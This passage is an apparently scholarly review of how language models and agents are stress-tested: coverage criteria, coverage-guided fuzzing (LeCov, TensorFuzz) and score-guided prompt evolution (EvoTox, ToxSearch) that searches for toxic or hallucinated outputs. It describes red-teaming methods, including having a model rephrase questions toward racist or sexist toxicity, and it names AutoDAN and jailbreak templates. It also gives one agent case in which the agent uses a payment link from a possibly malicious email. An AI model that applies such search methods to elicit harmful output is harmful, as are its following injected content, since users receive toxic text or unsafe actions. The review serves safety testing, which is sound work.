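*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between filled cells and failures. Its grid has 625 cells, formed from 25 levels of how indirectly a prompt makes its request and 25 levels of how much authority it claims. Judge models score each output from 0 to 1 on ten kinds of harm, and an output counts as a failure if its highest score is above 0.5. The results after 15,000 search steps per model were as follows.

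| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 394 (63%) | 227 (36%) | 452 (72%) |
| Cells with a failure | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Average score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage and no failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, another search method filled 63% of the cells and found failures in 73 of them. MAP-Elites filled 36% of the cells but found failures in twice as many.

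The finding of zero failures for GPT-5-Mini depends on the cutoff. Its highest score was exactly 0.50 with every search method, including random prompts, which may be an artefact of how the judges score. With a cutoff of 0.45, at least 40% of its filled cells would count as failures. The maps have no dimension for subject, so a search could fill all 625 cells with prompts about fraud.

### What archive coverage can certify

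Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, examine what a developer can conclude from a well-filled archive. They tested models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, not chatbots, but most of their argument applies to any grid. They define three kinds of coverage:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search has tried at least one input.
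- Exploit coverage is the share in which it has found a verified failure.
- Robustness coverage is the share for which the tester has a valid upper limit on how severe any failure in the cell can be.

GPT-5-Mini had visitation coverage of 72% and exploit coverage of zero. Its robustness coverage can't be inferred from either figure. Running more prompts can reveal a worse failure, but it can't establish an upper limit on severity, because an untried prompt in the same cell might produce a worse one.

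Even robustness coverage limits only the average. Suppose failures in a share $\rho$ of the cells have a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, and failures in the other cells have a severity of at most $U$. Then

$$\text{average severity} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U.$$

If 96 of 100 cells have a severity of at most 0.02 and the other four could be as high as 1, the average is at most about 0.06, but the worst cell could still be 1. Shihab and Afrin showed this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, the highest of which was 1. The worst severity didn't fall as coverage rose from 55% to 82%, and it was still 0.62 after 96% of the cells had been covered and repaired.

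To limit the worst case, a tester also needs to know how far untested inputs are from tested ones. If every tested input has a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{worst severity} \le \varepsilon + L\,r,$$

where $r$ is the greatest distance from any possible input to the nearest tested one, and $L$ is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. It is hard to see how anyone could establish these numbers for prompts to a chatbot, where changing one word can reverse the answer.

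Shihab and Afrin's archive was a 5 by 5 grid, with five kinds of edit at five sizes, and they warn that such a grid does not cover natural language. Two edits in the same cell may have quite different meanings, and a new kind of edit may not fit in any cell. With the same budget, MAP-Elites found failures in 40% of the cells, while random search and trying every cell in turn each found them in 48%. For a grid this small, trying every cell in turn is simpler than MAP-Elites and no less effective.

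### Coverage of retrieved documents

Some systems provide a ready-made list of units to cover. In retrieval-augmented generation, these units are chunks, the short passages into which the developer splits a collection of documents. The system retrieves the few chunks that best match the user's question and gives them to the language model along with the question.

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, count the chunks that a test suite retrieves. If $C$ is the set of all chunks and $R_k(q)$ is the set of $k$ chunks retrieved for question $q$, the coverage of a suite $X$ is

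$$\mathrm{CC}(X)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{q\in X}R_k(q)\right|}{|C|}.$$

In one example, a user asks how much a company's revenue grew. The system retrieves one chunk with the 2023 figure ($8 million), one with the 2024 figure ($10 million) and an irrelevant one about the headquarters. It correctly answers 25%. If the system retrieves the same three chunks for every question in the test suite, the suite covers only 3% of a 100-chunk collection, even if all the answers are excellent.

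Retrieval coverage matters for hallucination because a model that receives the wrong passage must either decline to answer or answer without support. A chunk that no test has retrieved may be out of date, or the search may keep returning a similar one instead. The tester needs only the system's retrieval records to find such a chunk, and can then read it and write a question about it.

Kim and colleagues tested the criterion on one collection of patient records and four of financial documents. Running every available question retrieved only 13% to 38% of the chunks, partly because questions in the financial collections were written for whole pages, which the system had split into several chunks. Choosing questions that retrieved new chunks reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times faster than random selection, but in the collection with the lowest maximum, half of the attainable coverage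 is less than 7% of the chunks.

Kim and colleagues report that the guided order also did 10% to 25% better than random order on a standard measure of how early faults appear in a test run. Part of this gain comes from how they counted faults. They treated two failures as one fault if the questions had retrieved nearly the same chunks, so an order that favours new chunks will naturally reach new faults sooner.

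The results for hallucination were mixed. On the financial documents, testing in the guided order found answers unsupported by the retrieved text 10% to 21% earlier by this measure. On the patient records, the improvement was under 1%, and random order did slightly better on a related measure of support. An answer counted as a failure only if it scored zero, so one with nine supported claims and one invented claim would have passed.

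### Coverage of written requirements

A tester can also take the units of coverage from a specification. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) measure the share of a prompt's requirements that a test suite checks. The suite tests Python programs that a language model has written from the prompt, not a chatbot's replies.

One prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. Suppose the generated program omits the check for this last case. A test with $n = 1$ and $m = 5$ runs every line of the program and passes. A test with $n = 7$ and $m = 5$ exposes the fault, but it looks redundant under code coverage because it runs no new lines. Testing against a list of requirements can reveal missing code, which code coverage can't detect.

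To match tests with requirements automatically, Tambon and colleagues ask a second language model whether a test follows from the prompt. They then artificially increase this model's attention to one requirement and ask again. The test $T$ covers requirement $R_i$ if

$$H(T\mid R_i^{+})-H(T\mid R)<\tau,$$

where $H$ is the model's surprise at the answer "yes", $R$ is the full prompt, $R_i^{+}$ is the same prompt with extra attention on $R_i$, and $\tau$ is a threshold of zero or slightly below. The second model has to be open so that the tester can adjust its attention.

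The researchers then had a language model write extra tests for faulty programs, guided by either uncovered requirements or unexecuted lines of code. Tests guided by requirements detected 49% of the faults in one collection of programs and 57% in another, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the model guided by code coverage was given the faulty program and may have copied its mistakes into the expected answers. In the first collection, the tests guided by code coverage triggered 61% of the faults but detected only 18%.

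Chatbots have written requirements too, such as a policy on threats or an instruction to admit uncertainty. A tester could list these and look for any that no test covers, which would be useful even if they matched tests to requirements by hand. It is unknown whether the attention method would work for open-ended replies.

### Choosing the categories

Suppose two testers check the same chatbot for the same ten kinds of toxic output. Alice writes single questions in four languages, including English. Ben writes only in English but uses four formats: single questions, long conversations, documents to summarize and stories to continue. Each has a grid of 40 cells, fills every cell and reports 100% coverage.

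On Ben's grid, Alice's suite covers 10 of 40 cells, or 25%, because she wrote only single questions. Ben's suite also covers 25% of Alice's grid. Combining the dimensions gives a grid of $10\times4\times4=160$ cells, and the two suites together cover 70, or 44%. Neither suite tests long conversations in languages other than English or checks for false statements. Both testers correctly reported 100% coverage, but those figures are of little use to a developer who doesn't know which grid each tester used.

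A tester can also raise coverage by merging categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) sorts risks drawn from government regulations and company policies into 4, 16, 45 or 314 categories, depending on the level of detail. A suite with one prompt for each of the 16 categories has 100% coverage at that level. If each prompt belongs to only one category at every level, the same suite covers 36% of the 45 categories and 5% of the 314.

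Test designers can choose from many lists of AI risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports that one repository draws on 74 frameworks. A sensible check is to score a test suite against a list that its author didn't write. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of the 45 categories used in AIR-Bench. The omissions included discrimination against people with protected characteristics, which matters for a toxicity test.

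A large number of tests doesn't guarantee broad coverage. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions into risk categories based on EU rules for AI and found none about evading human oversight.

Measured coverage depends on both the list of categories and the rule for counting a category as covered. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that seven of 40 benchmarks partly address robustness and reliability but none treats it as a primary subject, so whether that category is covered depends on whether partial attention counts. Most grids also weight every cell equally, regardless of how often real users send that kind of prompt.

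### Gaps in agent benchmarks

Categories are especially hard to choose for agents, whose failures often lie in a sequence of actions rather than in the text. Huo and colleagues suggest that coverage for agents might count patterns of tool use, memory states and effects on the outside world. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing categories by asking whether the fix for a known failure also prevents a new one.

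The SafeAudit tool starts with an existing benchmark and uses a language model to turn the benchmark's unsafe cases into rules about what the agent must or must not do. It keeps a small set of rules that together prevent all the unsafe behaviour in the benchmark. Another model then writes 500 new test cases for the same agent tools, and the researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. The uncovered rate is the share of the new cases in which the agent still behaves unsafely with every rule in place.

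In one such case, a user asks an agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link in the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, possibly malicious email. The benchmark had no case like this, and its rules didn't prevent the mistake.

Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks in four settings each, such as email or travel booking, with three agents. They conclude that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. The average rate in their main results is about 31%, but 17 of the 36 individual rates are below 20%, including all 12 for the AgentHarm benchmark. Each rate is a share of the cases SafeAudit generated. Nobody knows the full set of unsafe patterns, so the audit can't show what share of that set a benchmark misses.

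The rate also depends on the agent. For the same health-related tests, it was 70% with GPT-4o-mini, 18% with Llama-3.1-8b and 13% with GPT-5. Because the benchmark was the same, these differences partly reflect how well each agent applied the rules to new situations. GPT-5's rates across five settings were between 7% and 13%, close to the judge's own error rate of 8.5% in an earlier check, so false alarms could account for a large part of the apparent gap in the benchmark for that agent.

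## Fuzzing guided by coverage

Testers can use a coverage criterion while building a test suite to decide which prompts to develop further. AFL uses the transitions in a program this way, and since 2018 researchers have tried to do the same with neural network activations.

### From programs to neural networks

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, appear to have been the first to apply coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. They considered neuron coverage as the feedback but rejected it as too easy to satisfy, since other researchers had covered nearly every neuron of a digit classifier with 25 images. They wanted a measure that would be hard to exhaust and would keep rewarding small steps. TensorFuzz therefore compares whole sets of activations. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, and $Q$ is the collection of inputs kept so far, the tool keeps a mutated input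 $x'$ when

$$\min_{x\in Q}\lVert a(x')-a(x)\rVert > L,$$

where $L$ is a distance that the tester chooses. Odena and Goodfellow found that activations from the final layer, or the one before it, were often enough.

In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow ran TensorFuzz on a small language model that wrote Shakespearean text one character at a time. TensorFuzz changed single characters in the opening text and searched for openings that led the model to write any of ten banned words. In 24 hours it found six of the words, while random search found one. This is weak evidence because each method was run only once, on a tiny model. The setup handled randomness well, though, because they measured coverage before the model began to write and reset the random seed for every sample, so rerunning an opening gave the same result.

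In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) built a similar tool for image classifiers and compared six coverage criteria for guiding it. The tool starts from images that the network classifies correctly and changes properties such as brightness and rotation. It records the altered images that the network misclassifies, and returns the others to the pool if they raise coverage. Across seven networks, the tool found about 19,500 failures when guided by plain neuron coverage, and between 34,600 and 54,200 with each of the other five criteria.

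### The loop in LeCov

Xie and colleagues adapted this loop to language models in LeCov. Their algorithm has seven steps:

1. Put the seeds in a queue, start an empty list of failures, and set a limit on the number of tests.
2. Take the next prompt from the queue.
3. Mutate it.
4. Run the model on the mutated prompt, and record the answer and the model's internal state.
5. If the answer is a failure, add the mutated prompt to the list of failures.
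6. If the answer passes and the prompt exercised a new unit, add the prompt to the queue.
7. Go back to step 2 until the number of tests reaches the limit, then return the list of failures.

LeCov never returns a failing prompt to the queue for further mutation, so coverage only affects the choice among prompts that the model has already handled correctly. This keeps the queue from filling up with near copies of one bad prompt, but it also means that LeCov can't take a prompt that produced a mildly rude output and mutate it into one that produces a seriously toxic output. TensorFuzz checks coverage and failure separately, so a failing input that adds coverage stays available for mutation.

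The algorithm can't work as printed. Each round takes one prompt from the queue and adds at most one, so the queue never grows, and it shrinks whenever a mutated prompt fails or adds no coverage. With 100 seeds and a failure rate of 76%, the queue would be empty within about 130 tests. The actual program presumably returns used seeds to the queue or makes several mutants from each, but the paper doesn't explain which.

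Suppose a tester starts with the question "Which planet is the second closest to the Sun?" and the reference answer "Venus". In the first round, the tool inserts a semicolon after "is". The model answers "Venus", and a few neurons pass the threshold for the first time, so the tool adds the prompt to the queue. In the second round, the tool replaces "closest" with "nearest" in that prompt. The model again answers correctly, but in a full sentence that also mentions Mercury. The longer answer activates more new neurons, so the tool adds this prompt to the queue too.

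In the third round, the tool deletes the word "second". The question is now which planet is nearest to the Sun, and the model correctly answers "Mercury". The reference answer is still "Venus", so the judge marks the reply false and the prompt goes on the list of failures, although the model has answered all three questions correctly.

### Mutations that change the answer

LeCov has five mutations: replacing a word with a synonym, deleting a word, inserting a word, swapping two words, and inserting punctuation. Deletion can change the right answer to a factual question, as the planet example shows, and so can swapping. The right answer to "Is Venus hotter than Mercury?" is yes, but it becomes no if the tool swaps the two planets.

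These mutations were not designed for factual questions. Four of them come from *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019), which used them to enlarge the training data for text classifiers. In one of its examples, deletion reduces a "sad, superior human comedy" to a "sad, superior human". The result is barely English, but a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative can still learn from it. To check that the mutations usually preserved such labels, Wei and Zou altered test sentences and found that a trained network's representations of most copies stayed close to those of the originals. Training worked less well when they deleted or swapped a large share of the words.

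In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) proposed inserting punctuation instead, partly because deletion can lose information. Inserting punctuation keeps every word in its original order, which makes it the safest of the five methods for factual questions.

Mutation strength also matters. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Evaluation and Improvement of Fault Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) for their mutations but don't give their own settings. By default, that paper's method replaces or inserts one word at a time and deletes each word with 1% probability. At that rate, deletion leaves a nine-word question unchanged about 91% of the time, and those tests are mostly wasted. A higher rate would waste fewer tests but remove more words like "second".

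The same paper shows that stacking mutations can ruin a test. On most tasks, the researchers applied three random mutations to each prompt, and the models' accuracy changed by less than 5%. But on the task of deciding whether two pieces of code did the same thing, two or three mutations lowered accuracy nearly to the level of random guessing, so the researchers used only one. Mutations also accumulate in LeCov's loop whenever a mutated prompt returns to the queue.

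A change in the prompt's meaning matters less when testing for toxicity. A classifier such as Llama Guard judges the output without a reference answer, so a threat still counts as a failure even if the prompt has lost a word. The tester may doubt, though, that any user would send such a garbled prompt.

### Keeping the meaning

The best safeguard in this line of work is the one DeepHunter uses for images. It allows only one geometric change, such as a rotation, in an image's whole history, and it limits changes to the pixels. Let $L_0$ be the number of changed pixels and $L_\infty$ the largest change to any one of them, on a scale of 0 to 255. DeepHunter accepts an altered image if

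$$L_0<\alpha\,\mathrm{size}(I)\quad\text{or}\quad L_\infty<255\,\beta,$$

where $\mathrm{size}(I)$ is the number of pixels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fractions that the tester chooses. An image can therefore change a lot in a few places or slightly everywhere. The tool compares each new image with the original, or with its rotated copy, instead of with the image it has just mutated. Small changes therefore can't add up unnoticed over many rounds.

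A prompt fuzzer could also compare every mutant with its original seed, but words have no good equivalent of the pixel limit. A similarity model would probably accept both versions of the planet question, because they differ by a single word. Terragni points out that a similarity score used to decide whether two outputs agree effectively becomes part of the oracle. The same is true of a score used to decide whether two questions are equivalent, because its mistakes cause false alarms.

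Other researchers choose mutations that are less likely to change a sentence's meaning. Ren and colleagues rejected word swaps because swapping can turn "I saw a man with a telescope" into a sentence about a telescope with a man. Instead, they replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated text. Even these mutations are only fairly safe, since "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" can have different answers. Cho and colleagues' catalogue of metamorphic relations includes one for question answering in which a change of tense should change the answer, and another in which it should not.

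A language model can write more natural variants, as *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) illustrates. One of its two mutations finds the word that most influenced the prediction and removes or weakens it. This is a reasonable way to test whether a classifier relies too heavily on one word, but in a factual question, that word may determine the answer. Cho and colleagues conclude that false alarms are unavoidable even when language models write the variants.

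Rerunning failed tests doesn't reliably remove false alarms caused by a bad input change. When Cho and colleagues repeated failed tests, 46% of these false alarms failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures. A model that consistently answers the altered question correctly will consistently appear to fail, because the test still expects the original answer. A tester who kept only the most repeatable failures would therefore increase the share of these false alarms. For factual questions, a person or a second model probably has to answer each mutated question, or at least confirm that the original answer still applies.

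### What guided testing found

Xie and colleagues tried LeCov's loop on LLaMA2-7B and Vicuna, with three sets of factual questions and one set of toxicity prompts. Averaged over the criteria and datasets, the test success rate (the share of tests that expose a failure) was 76% on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 57% for the baseline methods, and 49% on Vicuna, compared with 43%. These figures are mainly of historical interest now, but the experiment is still the most direct test of whether neuron-level coverage can guide a search for false and toxic outputs.

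Two of the three baselines were versions of AutoDAN, a tool that evolves prompts to make a model comply with harmful requests. AutoDAN generates prompts differently and for a different purpose, so a better score than AutoDAN's doesn't show that coverage was responsible. The informative baseline is the third, random queueing, which runs the same loop but decides at random whether a passing prompt joins the queue. Any difference in results should therefore come from how prompts are chosen for the queue.

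The paper's text gives one success rate for random queueing, which is 60% with LLaMA2-7B on the NQ-Open questions. The AutoDAN versions reached 66% and 70% there, and the loop guided by instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) reached 86%. IHNC counts neurons that pass a threshold at any token, and it was the best guide in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The better AutoDAN version generally beat random queueing, so the average gap between guided and random queueing on LLaMA2-7B may well have been larger than 19 points.

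Even this comparison has a weakness, because random queueing and the coverage check may accept passing prompts at different rates, and the paper doesn't give either rate. If random queueing accepts half of the passing prompts and the coverage check accepts one in twenty, the prompts in the two queues will have accumulated different numbers of mutations. A stricter comparison would accept prompts at random but at the same rate as the coverage check.

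The success rates also don't show how many failures the mutations caused. DeepHunter started only from images that the network had classified correctly, so every failure followed from a change to the image. Xie and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for their questions. A model that answers half of the original questions falsely could have a high failure rate with almost any mutation, or without one.

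### Guidance when little is left to cover

Surprisingly, IHNC was the best guide even though it had the least left to cover. In LeCov's first experiment, tests from a single question category covered 91% of LLaMA2-7B's neurons under this criterion, and tests from all the categories covered 99.6%. If having many uncovered units made a criterion a better guide, top-k coverage and the attention criteria should have outperformed IHNC, since their scores were far lower.

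Coverage can still provide some feedback when the score is nearly complete. In a network with 320,000 neurons, 91% coverage leaves about 29,000 uncovered and 99.6% leaves about 1,400. A prompt needs to activate only one of these to join the queue. Coverage also starts well below these figures, so it may have guided the fuzzer mostly early in the run.

The remaining neurons may be hard to reach with word-level mutations. Most of the neurons that the single-category tests missed passed the threshold once the seeds came from every category. They apparently respond to other subjects, and changing the punctuation of a question about nutrition does not make it a question about law. A tester in this position would do better to add new seeds than to keep mutating the old ones.

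A low coverage score does not guarantee useful feedback either. When plain neuron coverage guided DeepHunter on the image classifier ResNet-20, coverage rose only from 7.5% to 10.8%, and no new coverage appeared after 24 batches. The tool found no failures, while it found at least 6,100 on the same network with each of the other five criteria. With nothing new entering the pool, it kept making single changes to the same images, and one limited change was rarely enough to cause an error. The share of mutated inputs that the tool keeps is a better sign of whether coverage is still guiding the search. When that share is close to zero, the tool is mostly mutating the seeds over and over, and when it is close to 100%, the tool is hardly selecting at all.

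Answer length might explain why IHNC did so well. IHNC rises with the length of the answers, so it tends to keep prompts that produce long answers, which contain more claims that may be false. If so, a tester could get much of the benefit by queueing the prompts with the longest answers, without recording activations.

Another possible explanation is that coverage favours strange prompts. Inserting a word from an unrelated subject is more likely to activate new neurons than inserting a comma. If the model still answers correctly, the tool adds the prompt to the queue and mutates it again, so later tests may be further from the original question and produce more false alarms. Xie and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by comparing answer lengths and checking a sample of the failures by hand.

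### The cost of a test

Testing a language model allows far fewer runs a second than the 500 or more recommended for AFL++, because a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes through the network and a judge then has to assess the answer. Xie and colleagues used two graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each for models that are small by current standards.

Tracking coverage makes each test take longer. Based on the times Ren and colleagues report for text generation, it adds about 0.2 seconds per test for plain neuron coverage and 0.8 seconds for three criteria together. In that added time alone, AFL++ could run an ordinary program 100 to 400 times.

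Guidance can still be worthwhile if it finds enough extra failures. Let $c$ be the cost of generating and judging one test, $g$ the extra cost of tracking coverage, and $p_r$ and $p_g$ the shares of random and guided tests that fail. Guidance finds more failures for the same money only if

$$\frac{g}{c}<\frac{p_g}{p_r}-1.$$

With the NQ-Open figures of 86% and 60%, tracking could add up to 43% to the time each test takes before guidance lost its advantage. With Vicuna's averages of 49% and 43%, the limit is 14%. If generating and judging a test takes two seconds, plain neuron coverage adds about 10% and the three criteria together add nearly 40%, so only plain neuron coverage would be worthwhile on Vicuna. These limits assume that the failures are real. If guidance also produces more false alarms, people will have to spend more time reviewing the results.

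### Later tools

Ren and colleagues later ran the experiment most similar to LeCov's and found a smaller advantage for guided over random mutation. Their loop is nearly the same and also excludes failing prompts from the queue, but it makes several mutants from each seed, so the queue can grow. They started with 1,000 seeds, generated 10,000 tests and kept a passing prompt if it raised coverage on any of three neuron criteria.

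They defined failure differently from LeCov. For classification, they counted prompts that kept roughly the same meaning but changed the model's output. For text generation, they measured how far the output's word overlap with a reference text fell. That overlap can fall when a correct answer is worded differently, and it may hardly change when a false answer differs from the reference by only one name. Their experiment tests the loop with safer mutations, but it uses older neuron criteria than LeCov's and doesn't repeat LeCov's search for false and toxic outputs.

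Most other fuzzers for language models no longer use coverage as a guide. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes earlier tools that use classifiers or likelihood scores to choose which prompts to mutate. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) use verdicts on the outputs to choose mutations for questions about images. The mutations are meant to preserve the meaning, but they add irrelevant context and extra constraints, raising the average prompt length from 122 to 2,042. Such long prompts cost more to run and make it harder to check that the original answer still holds. But the method needs only the model's outputs, so Zhou and colleagues could use it on Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model.

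## Search guided by a toxicity or hallucination score

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a prompt if it increases coverage. Most later tools instead keep a prompt if its output scores worse for toxicity or hallucination than earlier outputs. Suppose one prompt gets a polite reply and activates fifty new neurons, while another gets a mildly rude reply and activates none. LeCov would queue the first prompt, while a search guided by toxicity would keep the second.

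A tester can calculate the score from the output alone, so the method works on closed models. The search can also use small increases in the score. If a changed prompt raises the toxicity score from 0.1 to 0.2, the output is not yet a failure, but the search can continue from that prompt.

### EvoTox

Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, present EvoTox, which evolves one prompt at a time. It works as follows:

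1. Take a question from HarmfulQA, a collection of about 1,900 questions on harmful subjects, and score the model's answer.
2. Ask a second language model for five rephrasings, each aimed at a different kind of toxicity: homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist or general.
3. Run the tested model on all five and score the answers with Perspective. The score is the highest of six, which include insult, threat and profanity.
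4. If the best rephrasing scores at least as high as the current prompt, it becomes the current prompt.
5. Go back to step 2, for up to ten rounds or 50 tests.

If the current prompt scored 0.20 and the rephrasings score 0.05, 0.12, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.24, the one with 0.31 takes over.

Corbo and colleagues compared four versions of the search. The basic version gives the rephrasing model only the current prompt, and the second adds that prompt's score. A third also halves any score above 0.35, so a prompt that scored 0.40 counts as 0.20 and a rephrasing that scores 0.30 can replace it. This helps the search leave a prompt it can't improve. The most elaborate version adds a history of the last five rounds.

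They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The rephrasings came from the tested model itself, from Vicuna, or from a version of Vicuna without safety training. The baselines were random HarmfulQA questions, two other collections of harmful requests, ready-made jailbreak templates (text meant to make a model ignore its rules) and AutoDAN. The researchers repeated each test session 100 times and measured the difference by

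$$\hat A = P(E>B)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(E=B),$$

where $E$ and $B$ are the highest scores from a random EvoTox session and a random baseline session. A value of 0.5 means no difference. It was above 0.9 in every comparison, although jailbreak templates sometimes reached higher peaks.

Some of these comparisons favor EvoTox. AutoDAN aims for compliance instead of toxicity, and it did get the fewest refusals, but polite instructions for a crime would score low on Perspective. Random HarmfulQA questions are a fairer baseline, but EvoTox both rephrases its questions and selects among the rephrasings. Much of its advantage might come from asking for toxic rephrasings. A version that rephrased questions the same way but chose among the results at random would show how much the score contributes, as random queueing did for LeCov.

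The three simpler versions performed about equally well on average. Adding the history made results worse in 10 of the 11 model pairings. Rephrasings from the Vicuna model without safety training worked better than those from the tested model. The size of the rephrasing model made little difference.

EvoTox took an average of 22% to 35% longer per test than the baselines. Running the tested model took most of the time, at about 10 seconds per answer, compared with 0.1 seconds for the classifier.

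In a survey, 81 readers judged EvoTox's prompts slightly less fluent than the original questions (by 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1) but more fluent than jailbreak templates (by 0.50) and AutoDAN's prompts (by 0.13). Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists also rated a sample of answers for toxicity from 1 to 5. Answers to evolved prompts averaged 4.5, and answers to the original questions averaged 1.6. The raters were all Western European and agreed only moderately, but the difference is too large to dismiss. In preliminary runs, Perspective's average score levelled off at about 0.35, below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so the classifier probably scored toxicity lower than the clinicians did.

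### ToxSearch

In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell (2025) evolved a population of prompts instead of a single prompt. They started with 100 questions, used Llama 3.1 8B both to write prompts and to answer them, and ran the search ten times for 50 generations. Early versions with a fixed population size quickly converged on a single topic and found no toxic responses, so they let the population grow.

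ToxSearch ranks prompts relative to the best score so far. By default, prompts that score at least 70% of the best score are "elite", and the search removes those that score 3% of it or less. The search normally picks one elite and one ordinary prompt as parents. It adds a second ordinary prompt when the best score has stopped rising, and a second elite prompt when the average score is falling.

Twelve operators turn parents into new prompts:

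- Four make small edits: they replace a word with a synonym or an antonym, fill in a masked word, or negate a phrase.
- Six rewrite the prompt more freely, for example by changing its style, adding typing errors, or translating it into Hindi and back. One of them, borrowed from EvoTox, gives the writing model the ten highest-scoring prompts as examples.
- Two combine a pair of parents, either by matching similar sentences or by merging their content.

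Every operator lowered the toxicity score on average, mostly by 0.06 to 0.08. The search progressed only because it made many changes and kept the few that helped. Shelar and Desell recommend the small edits, which wasted fewer attempts. Antonym replacement produced an invalid prompt 5% of the time, against 44% for the operator borrowed from EvoTox. But 8.3% of the EvoTox operator's attempts went straight into the elite group, against 6.3% for antonym replacement, even with invalid prompts counted. An invalid prompt takes little compute if the tester discards it before running the tested model, so the EvoTox operator may well be the better choice. Only one of the 66 pairwise differences in elite-group entry rate was statistically significant, so any ranking is tentative.

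### Evolved prompts on other models

Shelar and Desell collected 437 elite prompts from their runs and tried each one once on six other models.

| Model | Average toxicity | Change | Invalid responses (mainly refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (original) | 0.342 | | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | −30% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | −39% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | −44% | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | −45% | 1.1% |
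| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | −45% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | −54% | 43.9% |

The paper describes this as a drop of roughly half on most models. It also concludes that prompts transfer best within the Llama family, but its figures suggest otherwise, since Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest toxicity and the most refusals.

Part of the drop may come from how ToxSearch selects prompts rather than from changing models. It scores each prompt on a single answer, so it favours prompts that happened to draw an unusually toxic one. For example, if every prompt scores 0.2 on half its runs and 0.4 on the other half, a search that keeps only prompts that scored 0.4 will report an average of 0.4. Rerunning those prompts on the same model would give an average of 0.3, a fall of 25%. Shelar and Desell could have measured this effect by rerunning the 437 prompts on Llama 3.1.

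The comparison also lacks baseline scores for the original questions on the six models, so it is unclear whether the evolved prompts did any better there than ordinary questions about harmful subjects. The 437 prompts are "elite" only in a relative sense. They scored between 0.28 and 0.60 on the original model, with a median of 0.33, so most of the answers would not count as toxic at the usual cutoff.

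### Fuzzing for hallucinations in images and text

The hallucination fuzzer that Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026 applies the same idea to false answers. It starts from 2,170 questions about images, sorted into three categories with three types each. Object questions test whether a model invents objects in the picture, their attributes or the relations between them. Instruction questions test whether it distorts the context it was given, answers an unanswerable question, or agrees with a false premise. Knowledge questions test whether it invents facts, references or details.

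The mutations are graded by difficulty. The easiest text mutation adds irrelevant sentences. Harder ones add several redundant constraints, make the syntax convoluted, or mention a misleading possibility and then deny it. The most extreme cites a supposed authority. Image mutations range from adding background clutter to supplying several different pictures, only one of which the model should use.

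The tool searches for combinations of mutations instead of individual prompts. For each type of hallucination and question format, it looks for the combination that produces the highest average hallucination score. One version, hill climbing, repeatedly alters a single combination and keeps changes that don't lower the score. The other treats 1,024 combinations as slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries each on four questions, then repeatedly picks the combination $i$ with the highest value of

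$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the combination's average score so far, $n_i$ is how often the tool has tried it, $t$ is the step number and $c$ sets how much the tool favours rarely tried combinations. By default it takes only 16 of these steps, so more than 98% of its trials belong to the opening round. It is close to a random search with a careful final check, in which the best three combinations run on all the training questions.

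Zhou and colleagues use several oracles to detect hallucinations. The main oracle compares an answer with lists of correct and tempting wrong answers, with help from a judge model. Other oracles split the answer into claims and check each against evidence, or have a judge grade the whole answer for severity. The severity grade matched human labels best, with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for the main oracle. The main oracle caught 91% of the hallucinations that people had found, but the published scores imply that only about 55% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations.

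By that measure, hallucination rates rose on all four models:

| Model | Original questions | Hill climbing | 1,024 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0% | 48.9% | 51.3% |

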